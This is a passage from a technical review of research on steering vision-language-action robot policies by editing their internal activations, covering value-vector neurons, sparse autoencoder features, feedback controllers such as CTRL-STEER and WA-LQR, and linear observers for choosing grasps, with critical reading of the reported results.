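Häon and colleagues' project page has videos of the UR5, which they caption as doing the task faster with "fast" neurons and slower with "slow" ones. The videos suggest that the arm did execute steered commands in some demonstrations. However, the captions don't include times or numbers of rollouts, and the "fast" caption is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that "fast" resembled the baseline.

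Offline and closed-loop tests can also rank models differently. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied models that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They blurred the oldest images in each model's memory and measured how much its proposed actions changed along a fixed, correct route. They then let the models move by themselves and counted successes.

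The actions proposed by one model, CorrectNav, were quite sensitive to blurring, but its success rate fell the least in the executed test, from 56.0% to 35.8% with 90% of the memory blurred. AwareVLN's proposed actions were less sensitive, yet its success rate fell from 58.2% to 15.7%. The offline comparison between models is rough because Makowski and colleagues normalised the scores within each model.

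### Lifting an object higher

Häon and colleagues' "high" neurons had little effect, but Jin and colleagues made a simulated robot lift an object higher by editing the action expert of π0.5. They multiplied the activation of one sparse autoencoder feature at a time by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 means no change. They measured how high a bowl rose in two LIBERO tasks, so raising an empty gripper could not count as a lift.

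With a factor of 1.5, editing one feature made the robot lift the bowl an average of 6.1 cm higher than in unedited rollouts from the same starting states. In the other task, editing a different feature increased the height by 7.2 cm. The robot completed the task in all 30 rollouts with the first feature and all 20 with the second. The evidence that an internal edit can increase height is better here than in the UR5 result, because the arm executed the motion and the experiment measured both the object's height and task success.

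Finding such a feature is still largely trial and error. Jin and colleagues tested six features per task, three chosen by a ranking and three at random, and one of the two successful features came from the random set. They call choosing the feature and strength an open problem. The layer they edited is also fragile. When they set its top-ranked features to zero, one at a time, average success across the four LIBERO suites fell from 96.4% to below 1%.

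Multiplying an activation may disturb the task less than replacing it with a constant, because multiplication leaves an inactive feature at zero, whereas Häon and colleagues' method keeps the selected neurons active throughout the rollout. The two studies also used different models, layers and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### How reliable are the labels?

The robot acts only on action tokens, so a neuron labelled "up" cannot move the arm just by raising the score of the word "up". Its value vector must also raise the scores of suitable action tokens, either directly or through its effect on later layers. Häon and colleagues test whether this happens for a whole group of neurons, but they do not trace which of the two routes is involved.

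The neuron groups mix different concepts. Three of the six "slow" neurons used on the UR5 have labels about safety, and two of the six "fast" ones have labels about risk. One "low" neuron has "low", "medium" and "high" among its top tokens. If "slow" steering reduces movement, the cause could be the neurons for "slow", those for "safe" or both. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a group can have inconsistent effects if it combines different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck".

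They also found that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks, and over time. A vector that matches "up" in one setting may behave differently in another, so an engineer would need to retest a group of neurons to reuse it safely on a new robot. Häon and colleagues do not know how fine-tuning affects steering, and they tested only pick-and-place tasks with a single arm. Jin and colleagues have since tried the same labelling method on a robot that had to approach one of two coloured targets.

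*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns more generally that VLA models can break the assumptions behind many tools for interpreting language models, such as having a single matrix that turns activations into output tokens. The tools may then return plausible numbers that no longer mean what they do for a language model. This problem is probably less serious for OpenVLA and π0-FAST, whose actions are part of the vocabulary, than for an action expert that outputs continuous motion.

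### Value vectors in navigation models

Makowski and colleagues also applied value-vector steering to DualVLN, a navigation model that gives directions as symbols such as arrows and uses a separate diffusion policy to generate motion. They chose neurons with a direction word among their top 20 tokens, then set one group's activations to 10 and the opposing group's to −10. The table shows how the motion tokens changed over five episodes.

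| Steering | Forward | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "forward", away from "turn" | +3.2% | −0.8% | −19.3% |
| Towards "left", away from "right" | +0.8% | −3.0% | +7.8% |

The intended motions became more common and the opposing ones less common, even though the model is not trained to output these words. But suppressing "turn" cut left turns by 19.3% and right turns by less than 1%. Five episodes are too few to show whether that asymmetry would persist. Makowski and colleagues do not report a comparison with random neurons for this test or say whether the steered model still reached its goals.

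Makowski and colleagues obtained a much larger effect on AwareVLN with a different method. This model sometimes writes out its reasoning before it chooses an action, but the rate fell from 12% of calls to 3% with an unfamiliar fisheye camera. They averaged the activations recorded when the model reasoned, subtracted the average from when it acted directly, and added the difference at one layer with a strength α. The reasoning rate rose to 20% at α = 0.5, 55% at α = 1, 90% at α = 2 and 100% at α = 4. Random directions of the same kind left it at 3% or lower.

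They then tested this edit on a physical robot in more than 40 trials across eight scenes. The model first ran unsteered, and an operator switched on steering with α = 3 if it took a wrong route without correcting itself or got stuck in a loop. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which matches 16 unsteered successes in 43 trials plus 16 recoveries from the 27 failures.

Only failed trials received steering, so the success rate could not have fallen. The study also had no control in which failed robots got a second chance without steering, so some might have recovered anyway. A robot can also correct a wrong route more easily than it can recover from knocking over a mug.

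## Does adjusting the steering during a run protect the task?

In the AwareVLN trials, an operator turned steering on only once the robot was in trouble. A controller can automatically decide when to steer and adjust the strength at every step. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* introduces one such method, CTRL-STEER, to address the fixed strength of static steering.

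### From a measured error to a steering strength

CTRL-STEER selects neurons by value vector, as Häon and colleagues did, and keeps ten that match the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". At every step t, it measures the height or speed of the hand, c(t), and subtracts it from a target c*:

e(t) = c* − c(t)

The height target is twice the hand's starting height, and the speed target is 30 cm/s. The unsteered model never exceeded either, so the error stays positive throughout an ordinary rollout.

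The simpler of the method's two controllers is a PID controller, a standard engineering tool named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With the published settings, it computes

α(t) = 4.0 · e(t) + 0.5 · [e(0) + e(1) + … + e(t)] + 1.0 · [e(t) − e(t−1)]

and then limits α to between 0 and 20, because stronger edits had harmed the task. All ten neurons get the same α. The proportional term pushes harder when the hand is far from the target. The integral term keeps growing while an error persists. The derivative term weakens the push when the error is already shrinking fast, which helps to prevent overshoot.

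In the earlier example, the policy corrects a tenth of any offset at each step, so a constant push of 5 mm per step lifts the hand by 50 mm. With feedback, the push could instead be proportional to the remaining error. If the target were 50 mm and the push were a tenth of that error, the hand would rise only 25 mm, where the push and the policy's correction cancel at 2.5 mm each. Adding an integral term would increase the push until the hand reached 50 mm. If the policy stopped correcting, the proportional push would fade to zero as the hand approached 50 mm, while the constant push would continue at 5 mm per step.

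Feedback can also make things worse if it acts too late. OpenVLA computes one command at a time, so α can change before every command. If a policy computes commands in chunks, α stays fixed and the arm repeats the same push until the next chunk. In the example without any correction by the policy, a chunk of 16 commands would carry the hand to 80 mm, the next would bring it back to 32 mm, and the swings would slowly shrink. With 25 commands per chunk, the hand would go to 125 mm, then to 62.5 mm below its original path, and each swing would be larger than the last. An engineer who moved a controller from OpenVLA to π0, which uses action chunks, would have to tune it again.

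CTRL-STEER could not produce the downward half of such a swing, because its α cannot go below 0. If the method replaces activations, as static steering does, α = 0 sets the ten neurons to 0 rather than leaving them unsteered. The paper sometimes describes the edit as replacing activations and sometimes as scaling them, so it is unclear which the method does.

### Why speed needs a history

A photograph of a robot arm looks much the same whether the arm is moving or has just stopped. OpenVLA keeps no record of earlier images. Measuring speed takes at least two positions, x(t) and x(t−1), and the time Δt between them:

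speed ≈ |x(t) − x(t−1)| / Δt

A single image can show height but not speed. CTRL-STEER concludes that a value vector may correlate with speed without giving direct control over it, so the steering strength has to depend on what the arm has been doing.

This argument seems right for the arm's actual speed but too strong for its commanded speed. OpenVLA's command contains a displacement, so one forward pass sets how far the hand should move next. In π0, a single pass sets the planned speed for a whole chunk of actions. However, OpenVLA cannot determine from one image whether the arm followed its last command or a stiff drawer held it back.

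### A controller trained on task success

A PID controller reacts to errors in height or speed, but it has no information about whether the robot is about to drop the mug. The second version of CTRL-STEER replaces the formula with a small network trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that it tries different strengths in simulation and learns from a reward. At each step, the network receives

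s(t) = [activations of the ten neurons, their change since the last step, the previous strengths, t/T]

where t/T is the elapsed share of the rollout. It then chooses a separate strength for each neuron. The reward is

r(t) = (height or speed at step t) + λ · (task success)

For height, the researchers tried λ = 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. Lifting the hand by 10 cm for all 900 steps of a rollout would add 90 to the height reward, before any discounting of later rewards. So even at λ = 100, completing the task is worth slightly more than that lift.

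This reward uses the measured height and speed, but the network does not receive them as inputs. After training, the controller's only information about the scene comes from ten activations and the clock. It also has no target height or speed, since more height or more speed always increases the reward.

The researchers trained a separate controller for each task, starting from the strengths that the PID controller had chosen. This starting point seems to matter, although the paper gives two different figures for how much. In the main text, success fell from 75% to 65% without it. In the results by suite for speed steering, success averaged 76.1% with it and 71.0% without it, and the lower figure is about the same as with no steering.

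### Task success on LIBERO

The main experiments used OpenVLA on the four LIBERO suites, with 20 rollouts for each of 40 tasks. The table averages the published results over the suites, so each success rate covers 800 rollouts.

| Steering | Success, height test | Mean hand height | Success, speed test | Mean hand speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Static, 5 | 70.8% | 79.1 cm | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
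| Static, 10 | 71.3% | 79.0 cm | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Static, 20 | 27.4% | 75.6 cm | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 79.1 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned | 73.9% | 78.7 cm | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Feedback clearly protected the task better than static steering at strength 20 did. But static steering at strength 5 protected it about as well as the PID controller did, and in the height test, static steering at strength 10 did too.

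The learned controller's advantage over the unsteered model is small. Chance could easily produce the 2.5-percentage-point difference in the height test. The 4.7-point gain in the speed test depends on a figure of 66.5% for LIBERO-Long, which does not match the supplement. The ten task results there average 58.0%, the same as the unsteered model's rate. With 58.0%, the learned controller's overall average would be 74.0%.

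The supplement also reports static steering with the best of several strengths for each task, chosen after seeing the results. In the height test, this averages 75.6%, above the learned controller. Choosing the strength this way inflates static steering's average, but the learned controller also had an advantage because it was trained on each task.

Success could improve for reasons other than steering the arm higher or faster. The controller was rewarded for completing the task, so it may have learned edits that help OpenVLA succeed regardless of their effect on height or speed. Training the same controller on task success alone would test this, but the paper does not include this comparison. It also does not report whether the test rollouts began from object arrangements that were absent from training.

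### How much did the motion change?

Feedback hardly changed the motion in these tests. With the PID controller, mean height stayed within 0.4 cm of the unsteered value in every suite. With the learned controller, it fell by 2.8 cm in LIBERO-Long and changed by less than 1 cm elsewhere. Mean speed stayed near 14 cm/s, less than half the target. Task success may therefore have been preserved partly because the steering had so little effect on the motion.

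Static steering at strength 20 did not raise the hand either. Mean height fell in all four suites, by 0.9 to 10.9 cm. In one LIBERO-Long task, the researchers attribute the drop to failed grasps, which left the robot with nothing to carry. On LIBERO, the height test thus shows little trade-off between steering and success, because the strongest setting did badly on both.

In response to this kind of criticism, the researchers note that mean height includes the time a hand spends near the table to grasp something, and that mean speed includes pauses. They therefore also report the 95th percentile of height and the "area above threshold", which adds up how far the hand is above a fixed height over the whole rollout. For speed, they report how far the fastest motion exceeds 20 cm/s. They also argue that a good controller should give up some height when height endangers the task.

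The extra measures also show little steering on LIBERO. With the PID controller, the 95th percentile moved by at most 0.5 cm, and the area above threshold grew by 1% to 2%, far less than it varied between rollouts. The learned controller increased the area by 5% and 8% in two suites, left it almost unchanged in a third and reduced it by 7% in the fourth. Speed above the threshold, which reflects the arm's fastest motion, barely changed with either controller. Static steering at strength 20 increased it in every suite, by up to 2.6 cm/s, but almost every rollout failed.

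The area above threshold is also flawed because it grows with the length of the rollout. A robot that hovers over the table until time runs out scores higher than one that lifts a bowl quickly and finishes. The point about giving up height is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if height had risen in the stages where greater height was safe. The paper does not report the strengths its controllers set, so readers cannot check when they reduced the steering.

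The direction words "up" and "down" may explain some of the missing effect. The search that found the ten neurons included both words, and the PID controller gives all ten neurons the same strength, so their contributions could partly cancel. The learned controller can set each neuron's strength separately.

The published PID formula is also hard to reconcile with the results. By the paper's measure, the hand's top speed in unsteered rollouts averaged about 22 to 24 cm/s. The error would then be at least 6 cm/s, and the proportional term alone would be at least 24, above the limit of 20. The controller would therefore have stayed at strength 20 for nearly the whole rollout, and a fixed strength of 20 failed 98% of the time. Since the controller succeeded in 72.5% of rollouts, the software probably uses different units or scales the error in a way the paper does not describe.

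### The mug and the microwave

One LIBERO-Long task asks the robot to put a yellow and white mug in a microwave and close the door. In the paper's illustrated rollouts, the unsteered arm stayed too low to place the mug correctly, and strong static steering lifted the mug into the top of the microwave. With the learned controller, the arm cleared the edge, placed the mug and closed the door. According to the researchers, the controller reduced the steering strength as the mug went in.

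Over 20 rollouts of this task, however, the unsteered model, the PID controller, the learned controller and static steering at its best strength all succeeded half the time. Mean hand height was 1.06 m without steering and 1.07 m with each of the three steering methods. The pictures show how a collision can happen and how feedback might avoid it, but the learned controller did not raise the success rate on this task.

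### X-VLA and SimplerEnv

The researchers repeated the height test on LIBERO-Goal with X-VLA, another VLA model. The success rate was 59% without steering, 25% with static steering at strength 20, and 60% with either controller. Static steering almost quadrupled the area above threshold, from 162 to 627, but the mean and 95th percentile of height fell. Longer rollouts would explain all three changes. The learned controller also raised the area, to 400, while the hand's mean height fell by 0.4 cm. It was rewarded for height at every step, which may have led it to keep the hand in the air longer.

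The evidence for feedback is better in SimplerEnv, where OpenVLA performed simulated pick-and-place tasks.

| Steering | Mean speed | Success, speed test | Area above threshold | Success, height test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 cm/s | 40.0% | 39.2 | 40.0% |
| Static, 20 | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% | 48.0 | 12.5% |
| PID | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% | 47.3 | 46.0% |
| Learned | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% | 48.1 | 47.6% |

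The learned controller made the hand 26% faster on average, and success also rose. Rollout length alone cannot explain the speed increase, because mean speed does not accumulate over time. Static steering made the hand 49% faster but cut successes by more than half. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* does not report the number of rollouts or how much the results varied, so it is hard to say how reliable these figures are. Still, this is the only test in the paper where feedback noticeably changed the speed without reducing task success.

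Steering adds a modest amount of computation. A step took 0.187 seconds without steering, 0.202 with the PID controller and 0.209 with the learned one. All the experiments ran in simulation, where software can read the hand's height and speed exactly.

### Feedback between layers

Feedback can also act inside the network before the robot moves. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) developed such a controller, WA-LQR, and applied it to world-action models, which predict future camera images as well as actions. They wanted the robot to keep working when the camera was turned, the gripper started in an unusual position or the images were noisy.

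For image noise, the steering direction v is the average difference between a model's activations for clean and noisy versions of the same input, so it points towards "clean". Constant addition, the static method in this study, adds a fixed multiple of v. WA-LQR measures how strongly v is already present, then adds only the amount it calculates is needed.

The calculation relies on local linearity. For small changes, each transformer block behaves almost like multiplication by a matrix. Let δz(l) be the deviation from the target at layer l, after compressing the activation to 64 numbers, and let δu(l) be the edit. Then

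δz(l+1) ≈ A(l) δz(l) + B(l) δu(l)

This has the same form as the equation for the hand's offset, except that l counts layers instead of moments in time. Hong and colleagues compared the approximation with the real network under random disturbances and found that the direction and size of the result matched closely.

WA-LQR then chooses the edits that minimise a quadratic cost over L layers:

cost = Σ [δz(l)ᵀ Q δz(l) + δu(l)ᵀ R δu(l)] + δz(L)ᵀ Q δz(L)

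Q sets the price of missing the target, and R sets the price of a large edit. In the simplest case, with a single layer and an edit that reduces the gap one for one, the best edit closes the fraction Q/(Q + R) of the gap. Equal prices close half of it, and an R nine times as large as Q closes a tenth. For many layers, the solution is a feedback law:

u(l) = K(l) · gap(l) · v(l)

Here gap(l) is the target strength of the feature minus its measured strength, and K(l) is a precomputed matrix. If the clean direction is already strong enough, the edit is close to zero.

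WA-LQR runs its feedback loop between the network's layers, within each of the refinement passes that turn noise into commands. It measures an activation, and its edit affects the layers that follow. Its objective doesn't include hand height, distance to the mug or contact force. New images change the activations after each chunk, so there is still a physical loop around the controller, but Hong and colleagues did not design the feedback gain K for it. Like the guarantee of Buurmeijer and colleagues, the calculation covers a quantity inside the network, so the clean direction could be exactly on target while the hand drifts past the mug.

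The strength of the edits depends partly on a preset schedule, regardless of what happens in the scene. R grows exponentially with each chunk, so the edits are strongest at the start of a rollout and then fade to almost nothing. If the robot knocked over a mug near the end, steering would do little to help it recover.

Hong and colleagues tested three models on LIBERO-Long tasks. The table gives average success rates with standard errors of roughly 4 to 5 points.

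| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Constant addition | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera turned | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper moved | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera turned | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
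| LingBot-VA | Gripper moved | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

WA-LQR did better than constant addition in seven of the eight rows, though several of the differences are small. The exception was Cosmos-Policy with noisy images, where constant addition raised success by about 41 points, the largest average gain in the study. Neither method helped much in LingBot-VA, where clean and disturbed activations were hard to tell apart. But with noisy images, constant addition lowered LingBot-VA's success by 21 points and WA-LQR lowered it by only 3, so adjusting the edit limited the damage from steering in a poor direction.

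The success of constant addition also depended heavily on its strength. With noisy images, Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 67.4% of rollouts at a strength of 0.1, but only 32.6% at 0.15 and none at 0.2. The table shows the best result from this range, which makes constant addition look easier to use than it is. Hong and colleagues also tuned WA-LQR, on one task per scene, but do not report a similar test of its sensitivity to its settings.

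### Feedback through the environment

Small flying robots provide a clearer case of feedback that changes behaviour and keeps the task intact. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, steered a policy that flies eight quadrotors to their goals around obstacles. A second network reads each robot's state and changes selected sparse autoencoder features:

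new feature = m · feature + c

This controller recomputes the multiplier m and the offset c at every step. Its inputs depend on the desired behaviour. To match a reference speed, for example, it receives the current velocity error. CTRL-STEER's learned controller does not receive this error. The feedback loop runs through the environment, since each edit moves the robot and the robot's measured motion determines the next edit.

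The feedback method reduced the average velocity error from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s across 1,000 simulated configurations. The share of collision-free runs hardly changed, from 99.0% to 98.7%, and about as many robots reached their goals. A fixed edit to one feature reduced the error only to 0.305 m/s. When the robots had to fly in square formations, a fixed edit increased the formation error and cut collision-free runs from 99.5% to 22.3%. The feedback method reduced the formation error by more than two thirds and kept 98.5% of runs collision-free.

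These gains seem to have come from combining current measurements, training that penalised crashes, and an edit that could both scale and shift a feature. An edit recomputed from the robot's current activations but not trained on rollouts reduced the velocity error only to 0.294 m/s, so feedback alone does not explain the gains. A trained edit that could shift features but not scale them reduced the error to 0.129 m/s, but collision-free runs fell to 80.6%.

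Das and colleagues also ran the formation controller on four physical quadrotors, without further training. They show example flights but don't report success rates. They give no guarantee of stability and have not tried the method on a VLA model. As with the navigation robots, a wrong course is easier to correct than a bad grasp.

### Steering the action flow

Wang, Galimi and colleagues (2026), in *Cue the Flow*, steer a physical arm controlled by π0.5, but they do not edit its hidden activations. Their method changes the direction in which the action expert shifts a block of commands at each refinement step:

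new direction = (1 + γ) · direction + β

A small added network computes γ and β from a marker for the target object's position in the image. The method edits the computation that produces the commands, after the layers have finished, so it is closer to changing the output than to activation steering.

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering can overcorrect the policy when the size of γ and β is not penalised. In 200 simulated rollouts per setting, success was 15.5% with a mild penalty, 11.5% with no penalty and 10.5% with a strong one. But the difference between 15.5% and 11.5% is only eight rollouts, and all these settings recompute γ and β throughout the run. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a constant strength causes overshoot or unstable grasps.

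The marker normally stays fixed because the system locates the target only once, at the start of a rollout. When Wang and colleagues moved the object during a run, the arm still adjusted to the object's new position. They attribute this to π0.5's own response to new images.

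## Can steering decide which object is taken and how it is grasped?

A robot that moves slightly too high or too slowly can still finish its task, but choosing the wrong object or gripping the right one in the wrong place is harder to correct. For example, if the robot dips a finger into the coffee while picking up a cup, the drink is already spoiled. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested whether their linear observer and controller can steer such choices, first in simulation and then on a physical arm.

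### Observability and controllability

Buurmeijer and colleagues use "feature" for any measurable property of the model's output or the robot's behaviour, such as the height of a lift or the part of a mug that the fingers hold. The term has a narrower meaning in "sparse autoencoder feature".

A property is feature-observable at a layer if one fixed function computes its value from that layer's activations for every input in the collection under study. It is feature-controllable to a target set if one fixed rule for editing that layer's activations leads, for every input, to a rollout in which the property falls within the set. Because controllability depends on what the robot does in the rollout, its definition includes the closed loop.

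Being able to read a feature from a policy's activations does not imply being able to steer it, or vice versa. Linear observers recovered the hand's position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit, which is not very surprising for models that receive the robot's joint state as an input. The observers recovered the commanded movements much less accurately, with a fit about a third lower on DROID's real-robot data than on LIBERO. A position that is easy to read may also be the wrong thing to edit. If an edit makes the network represent the hand as higher than it is, the policy might respond by lowering the hand.

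Real networks don't meet either definition exactly, so Buurmeijer and colleagues treat both properties as matters of degree. They measure how accurate the observer is and how often steered rollouts reach the target.

### The smallest push that changes the reading

The observer first averages the activations over all tokens, which gives a vector x. It then computes

reading = W · x + b

where W is a vector of weights and b is a number, both fitted to labelled examples. Adding a vector u to every token's activation shifts x by u and the reading by W · u. Any part of u at right angles to W leaves the reading unchanged, so the shortest sufficient u points along W. If u = cW, the reading changes by c‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the length of W. Setting this equal to the required change gives

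u = (target − reading) · W / ‖W‖²

The controller targets the upper limit if the reading is too high and the lower limit if it is too low. It adds nothing if the reading is within the limits. Buurmeijer and colleagues also prove that adding the same u to every token is the smallest overall change that shifts the average by u.

Suppose the observer predicts a lift of 0.25 m and the limit is 0.10 m, so the reading has to fall by 0.15 m. If the activation has only two numbers and W = (0.03, 0.04), then ‖W‖² = 0.0025 and u = −60W = (−1.8, −2.4). This changes the reading by 0.03 × (−1.8) + 0.04 × (−2.4) = −0.15 m. The push has length 3, whereas changing only the first number would take a push of length 5.

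If the observer predicts 0.12 m on the model's next run, the push shrinks to a length of 0.4. A fixed push would stay at 3. It would lower a reading of 0.30 m only to 0.15 m, still above the limit, and it would turn 0.12 m into −0.03 m, which makes no sense as a lift. Buurmeijer and colleagues show the same problem at layer 9 of π0.5, where a fixed addition can move the average reading into the target interval while individual readings remain outside.

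Even with the right push, the object may not rise by 0.10 m when the observer reads 0.10 m. The formula guarantees only the reading, regardless of what the later layers do with the change. The observer learned from unsteered activations, in which movement along W correlated with higher lifts. That correlation may weaken once the controller pushes the activations along W.

### Limits on lift

The lift test used π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial, with ten rollouts per method on each of ten tasks. Sampling did badly on this test and clipping did well. Prompting did not meaningfully change how often the lift stayed below 10 cm or exceeded 20 cm.

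Häon and colleagues' value vectors kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of rollouts but never raised it above 20 cm. This fits the UR5 results, where only the "low" neurons clearly changed the height.

Buurmeijer and colleagues plot their own controller's results without stating percentages, but they describe a substantial increase in the share of rollouts within the limits, with high task success. The contrast with the sampling test suggests that steering can produce motions the policy almost never proposes by itself.

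### Grasps and objects

The next tests gave the robot a choice between two grasps or two objects. In simulation, it had to pick up a wine bottle, which is more stable when held by its base than by its top. On DROID hardware, it could grasp a mug by the handle or the rim in one test, and choose between a suitable and an unsuitable object in two others. The table shows how often π0.5 made the preferred choice, over 100 rollouts per method for the bottle and 50 for each of the other tests.

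| Preferred choice | No steering | Prompting | Value vectors | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The observer-based controller did best in every row, and its lead on the two grasps is too large to be chance. With the bowls, it beat value vectors by only three rollouts out of 50, which could easily be luck. Even with 50 correct choices out of 50, the true error rate could still be up to about 6%, which would be high for a kitchen robot that might put plastic in an oven.

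The robot picked up the mug with every method, so those percentages describe only where it held the mug. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not evaluate the full blender and oven tasks, so steering might still interfere with a later step, such as placing the bowl in the oven. They state that the method does not guarantee safety and suggest combining it with filters on the robot's commands.

The 3% result for the wine bottle shows that an edit can strongly affect the choice in the wrong direction. Value vectors get their labels from words, and that procedure doesn't check which way the arm will move. A linear observer instead learns from labelled rollouts in which the robot took the bottle by the base or by the top, so those rollouts determine the direction of the edit.

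But this also means that the robot must sometimes make the preferred choice by itself. On hardware, Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers to the 50 unsteered rollouts that also served as the baseline. For the mug, only seven of those rollouts ended with a handle grasp. The steered rollouts were new, so reusing the baseline data does not explain the improvement. The experiments show that steering can make an existing choice more common, but none tested whether it can produce a grasp that the policy never makes by itself.

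### When the choice becomes final

Timing matters more for a grasp than for height, because later steering cannot undo a grasp the robot has already made. Buurmeijer and colleagues add that it may not be possible to tell early in a rollout which grasp the robot will eventually make. Steering therefore has to act after the activations contain information about the choice but before the fingers close.

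The hand's limited sideways speed can make this window shorter than it looks. Suppose the hand moves down by 1 cm per step and sideways by at most 0.5 cm per step, and the handle is 5 cm from the part of the rim that the hand is approaching. Reaching the handle takes ten steps, so the hand must start moving sideways while it is at least 10 cm above the mug. If the robot executes 16 steps per chunk and the last chunk starts eight steps before contact, editing that chunk is too late. The edit has to be made in the previous chunk, which starts 24 steps before contact, or 1.2 seconds at 20 steps a second.

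After a wrong grasp, a robot can sometimes let go and try again, for instance by setting down a wine bottle and picking it up by the base.

Jin and colleagues provide some direct evidence about timing, though it comes from edits that disrupt tasks. They set one sparse autoencoder feature in the action expert of π0.5 to zero during different parts of a rollout. They tested this on 12 LIBERO tasks, with 15 starting states per task from which the unedited policy had succeeded.

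| Period of the edit | Mean task success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 steps before the usual completion time | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps before it | 71.1% |
| An earlier period of 30 steps | 58.3% |
| Whole rollout | 16.7% |
| Last 30 steps, with a random feature | 91.7% |

The earlier edit did more damage on average than the late edit of the same length. However, Jin and colleagues chose the earlier period because the feature was especially active then, so the difference may come from the size of the edit as well as its timing. The pattern also varied by task, and in one task from the long suite, success was 80.0% after the earlier edit but 33.3% after the late one. An engineer therefore can't assume that early steering is stronger or that late steering is safer.

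### Why a choice may be easier to steer than a path

Choosing between two feasible grasps may need less steering than following a precise path, because the policy can carry out the chosen grasp itself. This is an inference that Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test.

If a hand is halfway between two possible grasps and the policy tends to complete whichever is closer, a small offset from the midpoint will grow. If each grasp is 3 cm away and the offset grows by 20% per step, 2 mm becomes about 31 mm after 15 steps, even if the steering stops after the first step. Near either grasp, the policy corrects small errors and brings the fingers into place.

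When the policy chooses between grasps, it amplifies the initial push from steering. But if it keeps correcting the hand's position, as in the earlier examples, it counteracts steering that holds the hand 31 mm above its usual path.

The way researchers score a choice also makes success easier. Any secure hold on the handle counts, even if the fingers land a centimetre from where the experimenter expected, whereas a path may have to stay within 1 cm of a target height.

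The hardware results fit this account only partly. The unsteered policy chose each of the two objects about half the time, and with steering it chose the intended object 100% of the time. Without steering, it grasped the mug by the rim in 86% of rollouts, and steering toward the handle succeeded in only 74%. This difference is consistent with a stronger existing preference requiring stronger steering to overcome. But the tasks also differed in the objects, the required precision and the quality of the observers. A better test would vary the hand's starting position between two grasps on the same mug and measure the weakest steering that changes the outcome.

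Steering that is too weak, or that changes direction late in the approach, could also bring the hand down between the two grasps, where a finger would hit the wall of the mug.

### Finding and changing sparse autoencoder features

A linear observer needs someone to name the property and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring directions without labels. It approximates an activation as a sum

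h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction and most of the numbers z are zero. Each direction is one feature, and its z says how active it is.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. For the vision-language backbone of π0.5, each layer's autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which at most 100 were active at a time. To interpret a feature, the researchers checked whether the robot was doing the same thing at all the moments when the feature was most active. They stress on their project page that there is no theoretical guarantee that a feature corresponds to a single human concept, which is one reason they also test the effect of steering it.

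Researchers commonly change a feature in one of two ways. Swann and colleagues add its direction d to the activation h with a chosen strength α, so h′ = h + αd. This has an effect even when the feature was inactive. Jin and colleagues multiply the feature's activity z by a factor m, so h′ = h + (m − 1)zd. Adding only the change in the feature preserves the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

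One of Swann and colleagues' features became active when the hand was above an object, just before a grasp. When they steered it from the tenth time step onwards in three LIBERO tasks, the robot approached the right object and then hovered above it without picking it up. Another feature was normally active while the robot carried an object. Steering it made the robot skip the grasp and move straight to the destination. In one rollout, the arm hit the basket and pushed it aside.

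These edits changed which stage of the task the robot was in, but not which object it chose. They also illustrate the timing problem, since the pre-grasp feature normally turns off once the grasp begins, but constant steering keeps adding its direction. This may be why the hand never descended. To improve the grasp, steering with such a feature would probably have to follow the stages of the task.

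Some features are also too specific to reuse. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand for each training dataset and used simple activity statistics to classify the rest as general or memorised. At layer 5 of the LIBERO model, only 32 of 2,044 active features counted as general, compared with 104 of 2,046 at the same layer of a model trained on the more varied DROID data. These counts are rough because they rely on few hand labels, but they suggest that a feature found with one mug on one table may well be useless in another kitchen.

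One DROID feature was active during pinch grasps of thin objects, such as plate edges and sugar packets, and about half as active during wider grasps. This makes it a candidate for steering how a robot grasps an object, but its activity may only reflect how far the gripper is open, in which case changing it would not change the grasp.

### Red chips and yellow chips

Jin and colleagues looked for features linked to particular moments. They identified points where the robot hand's path changed direction, grouped similar points across rollouts into events, such as an approach or a release, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed around those events. Setting each of the five top-ranked OpenVLA features to zero, one at a time, reduced average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. When they zeroed random features instead, average success was 68.7%.

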